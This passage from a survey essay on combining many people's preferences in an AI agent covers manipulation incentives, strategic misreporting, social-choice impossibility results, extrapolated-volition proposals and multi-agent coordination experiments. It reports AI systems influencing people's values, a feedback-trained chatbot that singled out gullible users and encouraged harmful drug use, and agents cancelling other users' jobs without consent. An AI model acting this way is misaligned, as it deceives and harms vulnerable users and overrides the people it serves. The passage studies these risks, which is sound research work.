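These safeguards protect evidence about the values people already hold. If the agent persuades Ben to want farms, he will later say so sincerely. The consistency constraint would forbid persuasion if the agent could foresee its effect, because Ben's predicted rating of farms would no longer match the agent's beliefs about his original values. But it would also forbid teaching him something that predictably changed his mind.

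Carroll and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, an agent that scores each moment by the person's values at that moment will seek such influence. In their model, a person has one of two sets of values, and a change from the first to the second is permanent. If the agent can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, every optimal policy changes the person once the agent plans far enough ahead. Short planning horizons cause a different problem, because a recommender that considers only the next click may choose clickbait and lose the user's trust later. Hibbard's use of present values removes the direct reward for changing people.

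A model can also rule out influence by assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that shares a person's reward but does not know the person's preferences. The preferences may change over time, but the whole sequence is fixed before the interaction starts, so the assistant cannot affect it.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that an AI system cannot avoid influencing preferences, since even asking about them can change them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, and they express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran would therefore judge an AI system partly by how people's values develop under its influence, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection.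 That test alone might not protect Carroll and colleagues' Bob, who approves of conspiracy theories once the system has converted him.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed the preferences they gave as feedback. An agent could exploit this by appearing more or less capable than it is.

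### Extra routes when there are many principals

An agent that serves many people can choose whom to persuade. Suppose 60 people share Ana's utilities and 40 share Ben's, so the average utility is 0.82 for the reserve and 0.68 for farms. The agent scores the outcome by the values people end up with.

| People the agent can convert | Best average with the reserve | Best average with farms | What the agent does |
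|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 | Builds the reserve |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.84 | Converts Ana's supporters and builds the reserve |
| 40 | 0.94 | 1.00 | Converts Ben's supporters and builds farms |

With enough persuasive power, the agent switches to the other plan, although people's original values are the same in every row.

The agent can also influence who counts. If it averages over the people who answer its questions, the best achievable average rises from 0.82 to 1 if either all of Ben's supporters or all of Ana's stay silent. Armstrong describes subtle ways to get convenient answers, such as putting certain questions to certain people, asking when they are tired, or using leading questions. A fixed list of principals removes the gain from silence if people who don't answer keep their weight and the agent keeps its earlier estimate of their values.

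An agent can also raise the average by concentrating on people who are easy to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as using drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible and rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details about their character. It encouraged them and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else.

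The average rating does not reveal this, because the users whom the chatbot harms rate it highly. Adding safety data to the training improved the chatbots' results on safety tests but hardly reduced the behaviour. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment cannot show how many real users would reward such behaviour, but it shows that a small minority can be enough to produce it.

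### Why people would exaggerate

People can distort the inputs without the agent's help. Ana's honest ratings of farms, a reserve and a reservoir are 1, 0.7 and 0, and Ben's are 0.2, 1 and 0. Each can exaggerate by giving 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other two options.

| Ratings | Average for farms | Average for the reserve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.6 | 0.85 | Reserve |
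| Only Ana exaggerates | 0.6 | 0.5 | Farms |
| Both exaggerate | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |

If Ana alone exaggerates, she gets an outcome worth 1 to her instead of 0.7. Scaling everyone's ratings to the same range does not stop her, because her false ratings already run from 0 to 1. If everyone in the larger group of 100 exaggerates, farms average 0.6 and the reserve 0.4. Averaging then amounts to a majority vote, and the agent builds farms, even though their true average utility is 0.68 and the reserve's is 0.82.

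*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that reward models trained on people's comparisons create a similar incentive because they rank options by Borda count. In the earlier example, where Ben's 40 supporters ranked farms last, the reserve won with an average of 70 per cent. If Ana's 60 supporters claim to like the reserve least, its average falls to 40 per cent and farms win with 60 per cent.

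The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that the difficulty extends beyond these rules. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in the 1970s. It covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. Such a rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. If at least three options can win and people may have any ranking, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins. With only two options, majority vote is strategyproof.

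Gibbard extended the result in 1978 to rules that use chance. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it amounts to a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either allows just two outcomes or lets one person choose from a fixed set.

### Demonstrations and the cost of lying

Gibbard's result still applies when an agent learns by watching people, if they know it will learn from what they do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies the 1978 theorem to a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations and then acts for all of them. Suppose the robot irrigates for the average number of hours they demonstrate. Ana wants 10 hours a day, Cleo 6 and Ben 4, so honest demonstrations give about 6.7. If Ana demonstrates 20 hours, the average is exactly 10. For a common family of learning methods, Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly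 find the best misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of calculating it offers little protection.

However, demonstrations can have consequences of their own. In an earlier paper also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) explored how the reward people lose by making bad choices discourages them from misleading the robot. The later paper gives a bound for the case where rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$ and people care $\beta$ times as much about the direct results of their demonstration as about what the robot does afterwards. A person who gives a false demonstration then loses at least $\beta$ and gains at most $M$, so nobody benefits from lying if $\beta$ is greater than $M$.

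Smaller costs also help. In a vote with three people and three options, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 reduced the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from one third to one ninth. But the protection weakens as the agent becomes more powerful, because a misleading donation costs Ben a little money while an agent like AIXI could decide the future of the whole valley.

### What strategyproof learning gives up

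Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider $k$ people whose comparisons train one policy. With an existing training method, a single strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Any strategyproof method removes the incentive to exaggerate, but in the worst case it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility, or 1 per cent for 100 people. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method must either follow one person, whose wishes may conflict with everyone else's, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be nearly worthless.

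Their own method is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each person's reward function separately and takes the median weight on each feature, allowing cautiously for estimation errors. A median is harder to move than an average. In the irrigation example, the median is 6 hours, and it stays there even if Ana claims to want 20 or Ben claims to want none. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons. But the guarantee assumes the policy can adjust every feature independently, which it can't do in the valley because water used for irrigation no longer flows in the river.

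*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes every strategyproof method as a set of menus. Each person faces a menu of possible system behaviours, and the system does what that person likes best on it. The menu depends only on other people's reports, so nobody can change their own menu by lying. One such method holds a separate vote on each question and ignores how strongly people feel. Another, random dictatorship, draws one person at random and follows that person's wishes.

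| Rule for the 100 people | Chance of farms | True average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Average of honest ratings | 0% | 0.82 |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 0.74 |
| Majority vote between farms and the reserve | 100% | 0.68 |

The losses here are far smaller than the worst-case bound, but both strategyproof rules lose utility because they don't account for how much Ben's supporters would lose from farms.

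Payments can restore information about how strongly people hold their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes proposals based on Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules, which charge people for the losses their reports impose on others. If Ana's report switches the choice from the reserve to farms, Ben loses 0.8 and she must pay the equivalent in money. Farms are worth only 0.3 more to her than the reserve, so she has no reason to exaggerate. However, the charge assumes that money is worth the same to everybody, which gives the rich more influence.

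### Could the agent bypass people's reports?

The impossibility theorems apply to inputs that people choose strategically. An agent with an accurate model of Ben could replace his ratings with a prediction of what he would say if he had no reason to lie, so his actual ratings would have no effect. If everyone in the group of 100 was exaggerating, using these predictions would raise the true average utility from 0.68 to 0.82.

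People can also manipulate whatever the agent learns its model from. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) analyses people who act out a false profile so that a regulator will offer them better incentives. They gain from this if the better incentives outweigh the burden of keeping up the act. If Ben knew the agent was watching, he might go fishing every weekend to seem more attached to the river. The agent could prevent this by observing him without his knowledge, but then he could not have consented to being observed.

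When Ben votes against farms, he gives evidence about his values and also refuses permission. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that giving people what they appear to want is not enough. They must also be able to refuse or leave, revise their aims, and take part in governing the systems that structure their choices. Even an agent with a perfect model of Ben would deny him this control if it built farms over his objection because it predicted he would come to like them. If its model was wrong, he would also have no way to correct it.

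The designers could show people the agent's estimates of their utilities and let them correct any errors. People could also use this to exaggerate, so the designers might limit each change to 0.2. Ana could then lower her rating of the reserve only from 0.7 to 0.5, and the reserve would still beat farms by 0.75 to 0.6. But Ben could not fully correct an estimate that was wrong by 0.5.

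## Defining the goal by a procedure: idealised deliberation and negotiated agreement

People's answers can contain mistakes that they would want to correct, even if designers protect those answers from tampering. Designers can instead specify a procedure, such as a long period of reflection or a negotiation, and make its outcome the agent's goal. They do not need to know the outcome in advance, but they have to choose who takes part, under what conditions, and what the agent does if the participants never agree.

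### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It starts from the gap between what people choose and their "volition", which is what they would choose if they knew better. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, thinks that simply handing Fred box A would not help him.

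The system would model every living person's mind and work out what each would want with more knowledge, more time to think, and more of the character they wish they had. It would also model how people would influence one another as they developed. It would then act on the wishes that agree.

More knowledge can settle some disputes. If Ana and Ben disagreed about the dam only because they had different estimates of the risk that it would burst, they would agree once they learned the true risk. But learning the risk would not make Ben prefer farmland to a wild river.

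Yudkowsky describes extrapolated wishes with three quantities:

- Spread is how unpredictable the wish is.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

A wish has more influence when more people share it, when they hold it more strongly and when they are clearer about it. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing these factors. Any formula would need a common scale for the strength of different people's wishes, so the procedure still faces the problem of comparing preferences between people.

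The system would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would justify stopping people from destroying cheesecake, but not filling their lives with it. Where extrapolated wishes diverge, the system would leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the whole extrapolation were too chaotic, it would ask a programmer or shut down.

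Waiting favours the wild river over the farms in the valley. Until the system chooses between them, the river runs free and Ana loses a harvest every year.

Yudkowsky revised the proposal within two days of writing it. He began treating the rules about agreement as provisional, because a procedure that requires compromise makes it very hard to vote for a better procedure. People's extrapolated wishes could replace the whole system, even with something that is not an AI. In a mailing-list post, he adds that the collective volition would also decide how the system's own code should change, so it is not an external target for the system to satisfy. AIXI's formula never changes, so the closest equivalent would be a fixed utility function that refers to the procedure's output and to any amendments that output calls for.

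### One person's reflection as a formula

Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" covers proposals that specify a goal through a process. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the utility of a possible world is how good the writer would judge it to be after idealised reflection. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) defines the idea precisely. It places a mathematical model of one person's brain in a simulated environment with enormous computing resources. The simulated person thinks for as long as necessary, and the utility function is whatever they settle on.

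If the simulation is a fixed program that eventually stops, its output is mathematically well defined, even if nobody knows what it is. An agent with unlimited computing power could run the program and use the result, but a real system would have to estimate the output and improve its estimate over time.

The only input is one person's mind. If the designers choose Ana, Ben's values count only as much as Ana decides after her long reflection. She might simulate Ben, consult him and give his values half the weight, or she might conclude that he is wrong. The definition therefore leaves the problem of disagreement to the deliberator. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

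The formula may also fail to describe the intended person. Suppose the designers record Ana's behaviour and take the simplest program that reproduces the recordings. If a program that fits them is 20 bits shorter than an accurate model of Ana, a simplicity prior gives it about a million times the weight, even if it behaves nothing like her from then on. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that any brain model simple enough for people to check will contain simplifying assumptions. Small errors matter more as the reflection gets longer. If every simulated day carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently distorting Ana's values, they would have less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting a century undistorted.

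The agent might also influence the deliberator. It acts to maximise a number that the simulated Ana's answer determines. If she bases her answer partly on a prediction of the agent's behaviour, the agent has a reason to behave in ways that lead her to choose an easy goal. It has no such reason if she ignores its behaviour.

Tamsin Leake's later proposal, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), specifies the person differently, using a real episode in which someone receives a file containing a question and later saves a file containing an answer. The formula locates both files in the agent's hypotheses about the world, replaces the question with another, and computes what the answer would have been. An answer can include notes and questions for another run of the episode, so many short episodes can add up to a long deliberation. Whoever writes the answer has to settle any dispute between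 Ana and Ben. The formula could also pick out the wrong file, such as a backup copy that nobody read.

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) does not use the simulated reflection. The agent searches its hypotheses for "precursors", which are agents that could have prevented it from running. It tries to identify the human users among them, infers their utility functions from what they do, and acts on those. An engineer who could have cancelled the launch would qualify as a precursor, but Ana and Ben might not, although they live in the valley. If several people qualify, the agent still needs a rule for combining their utility functions.

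### Would people's reflections converge?

Yudkowsky hopes for agreement partly because humans share a psychology, including hundreds of drives that people rarely notice because nearly everyone has them. He also expects moral progress to continue, and thinks agreement is most likely on the most obvious necessities. A system might assign a 99 per cent probability to the claim that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would accept some proposition, even if it could not predict any individual's response as reliably. The extrapolation would also find any moral argument that would persuade every open-minded listener, although he doubts that one exists.

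Even one person's reflection may have several endpoints. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who studies for years until he can design an AI, and grants that small accidents along the way would probably lead him to different designs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that learning is only one way preferences change. They can also drift, or change when someone deliberately takes up a new way of life. The later preferences need not be better informed, so more information does not determine which set the agent should serve.

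The order of discussion can also matter. In an invented example, Ana rates farms at 1, Cleo at 0.6 and Ben at 0.2. When two people talk, both move to the midpoint of their ratings, but only if they start at most 0.4 apart.

| First conversation | Ana ends at | Cleo ends at | Ben ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cleo | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cleo and Ben | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Further conversations change nothing, because the remaining gap is 0.6. Two of the three end up rating farms above one half in the first case and below it in the second. Without Cleo, Ana and Ben start too far apart to influence each other.

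Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions may lead to different stable endpoints, each optimal by its own criterion. He would be content with any of them if the result were a good place to live. This will not satisfy someone who thinks one endpoint is good and another terrible.

He would start with everyone now alive. He would advise a programmer whose values he finds abhorrent to include all of humanity and not rely on their own present values, and he applies the same advice to himself. The people included could later admit others, such as chimpanzees, but the chimpanzees would have no say in that decision.

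Including everyone does not protect minorities. Yudkowsky worries that only 20 per cent of people might turn out to care about kindness or fairness once their values are extrapolated. The other 80 per cent could vote to exclude that minority, or to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to build a bill of rights into the initial procedure, because that would impose the programmers' values on everyone else.

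As a possible safeguard, he suggests a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it. If the judge or the programmers reject an outcome, the team could try again, but he would allow only about three attempts in total, because otherwise it could keep trying until it got a result it liked. But a judge needs a standard for rejecting an outcome. People can already foresee ways for a long reflection to go wrong, such as a persuasive but bad argument or group pressure. If they would reject a result for such reasons, the procedure alone cannot define what they value.

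### When closer thought removes a conflict

Some disputes end without anyone's deeper values changing. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim one orange. They extend Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's decision theory, which treats both actions and outcomes as propositions that people can split into more detailed ones. For instance, "divide the orange" includes both "seeds to the arborist, rind to the baker" and the reverse.

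Their results assume that a person's present value for an option equals the value she expects to give it after thinking it through, and that she is unsure what further thought will reveal. Suppose Ana values a reserve at 0.7. On reflection, she realises that she was averaging two equally likely versions, one with orchards, worth 0.9 to her, and one without, worth 0.5. If she can choose between them, she gets the better version, worth 0.9, instead of the average of 0.7.

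London and Mohseni then consider a two-player game in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. One player splits an action into two versions, which changes both players' payoffs by small, independent random amounts that average zero. One player's gain then no longer has to equal the other's loss. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They prove that at the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff, both players expect to do better than before the split.

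The theorem does not show that the players will reach that equilibrium. It fails if the changes in their payoffs always cancel exactly, as they do in zero-sum games like chess and poker. If Ana and Ben both need all the water from a single spring, more detailed plans may not help them either.

A related result is that two people bargaining over a resource can both gain from discovering that it has two parts. Suppose Ana and Ben first split a valley evenly, which is worth 0.5 to each. They then realise that soil accounts for 80 per cent of the valley's value to Ana and water for 80 per cent of its value to Ben. If neither gets anything without an agreement, Nash's bargaining rule gives her all the soil and him all the water, worth 0.8 to each. If each valued soil and water equally, the discovery would bring no gain.

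London and Mohseni prove that both bargainers gain in expectation if their uncertainties are independent and they may weigh the parts differently. In a simple version of the model, the possible gains grow with that difference. The theorems for games and bargaining cover only two people and leave out the time and effort that reflection takes. They also assume that both people hold the same probabilistic beliefs, and London and Mohseni warn that the prospect of mutual gain may weaken if they don't.

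An AIXI-style agent already considers futures in full detail, so it does not need to split its own options. But it cannot find the better division of the valley if Ana's utility function contains only one number for "farms" and one for "reserve". Asking people to refine their values before the agent combines them could therefore help everyone. If the refined values still conflict, the agent still needs an aggregation rule.

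### Negotiated norms in place of a combined ranking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people should negotiate norms for each kind of AI system according to its role, rather than have the system maximise their combined preferences. For example, people expect self-driving cars to follow the rules of the road. People could accept the same norm for different reasons, and they would not have to rank every possible future.

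One of their objections to adding up preferences is that people's answers may not reflect what should count. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers would ignore whether the copying is fair to the writers, so a better rule might give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most people who judge offensive text do not notice a certain kind of discrimination, an average of their judgements will not reflect it. Developers could instead give more weight to the people most likely to be harmed.

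Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that no central planner could compute the best outcome for everyone, and that decentralised decisions, such as those in markets, can require exponentially less computation. This objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, but their political objection does. Every developer who could realistically build such a planner would have incentives to favour some interests over others, and the planner would concentrate immense power. The more capable the agent is, the more valuable control over its weights becomes.

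Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss two standards for a fair agreement: that everybody gains relative to a fair starting position, or that nobody could reasonably reject the terms. They find the second more promising. If people do not agree, a system could follow the norms they would hypothetically agree to. Where a system hardly affects anyone else, each party could also run its own system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous when the effects on others are large, but they expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a way to compare everyone's preferences.

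Even agreed norms can conflict in situations nobody planned for. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the river keeps 40 units of water a day and the farms get 60. Then a drought cuts the supply from 100 units to 70.

| How the agent resolves the conflict | River | Farms |
|---|---|---|
| The river's share comes first | 40 | 30 |
| The farms' share comes first | 10 | 60 |
| Both lose the same proportion | 28 | 42 |

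The two norms do not determine which row the agent should follow. The agent could predict what Ana and Ben would have agreed to if they had thought about droughts. To do so, it would need to know how much each cares about water and what each would get without an agreement, which are the inputs that bargaining rules require.

In 2025, Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed resource-rational contractualism, in which AI systems approximate such agreements with rules of thumb that take less computation, and put more effort into cases that need it. This would make ordinary cases easier, but the agent would still need a way to settle the dispute over the drought. The agreement has still narrowed Ana and Ben's disagreement to how to share a shortage of 30 units.

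### One agent for everyone or one for each person

Giving each person a separate agent would avoid the need for a combined goal, but Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because it is hard to reverse. A collective procedure could later produce a decision to leave individuals alone, but separate procedures would provide no way to change the rules for how they interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time.

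Separate agents may also fight. Ana assigns a utility of 1 to farms and 0.7 to a reserve, and Ben assigns 0.2 to farms and 1 to a reserve. Suppose each has an agent with an even chance of winning control of the valley, and a fight would destroy a tenth of the valley's value to each of them. Ana expects 0.765 from a fight, more than the 0.7 she would get from the reserve, so her agent has a reason to attack. Ben expects only 0.54 from a fight, compared with 1 from the reserve.

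The two agents could avoid the fight with a lottery that gives farms a 25 per cent chance and the reserve 75 per cent. The lottery is worth 0.775 to Ana and 0.8 to Ben, so both prefer it to fighting. A shared agent that maximised the sum of their utilities would choose the reserve. Ana gets more with separate agents because hers can credibly threaten Ben's.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements using language models in 77 scenarios. The simulated users shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group booking. Either one coordinator served everyone, or each user had their own agent, which could message the other agents. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

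| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes: share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen on time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, which involved group food orders and bookings, one user made a special request. Across the models tested, the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

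The teams failed in several ways. As the number of users sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the special request, but often placed the order before the message arrived. More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could read shared patient notes but not message one another did better than agents that could message one another.

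Simple changes removed much of the gap. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator's. With the computing budget, teams of four or eight did better than the coordinator after Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to rank jobs by value. The lead agent supplies some of the central direction that separate agents lack. The clinic instructions are closer to a negotiated norm, since every agent follows the same rule while serving its own patient.

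The experiment does not settle which arrangement is better when people disagree about values. The researchers had already decided how much each job was worth, and the users' requests conveyed those priorities honestly. A real coordinator would have to choose the weights and deal with people who exaggerate. The total score can also be high when agents behave in ways that users would object to. Some models' agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and the group usually scored higher when they did.

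Separate agents can also make the same mistake at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents based on a GPT model choose between roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip raised the agents' average travel time from 64 to 95 minutes. They crowded onto one road, although any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching to the other. Agents based on two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road.

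When Ezaki and colleagues mixed 15 agents with 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. Someone who followed an agent's choice would therefore have done worse than someone who chose for themselves. Separate agents for Ana and Ben would have different goals, but they could still misjudge the river in the same way if both used the same model.
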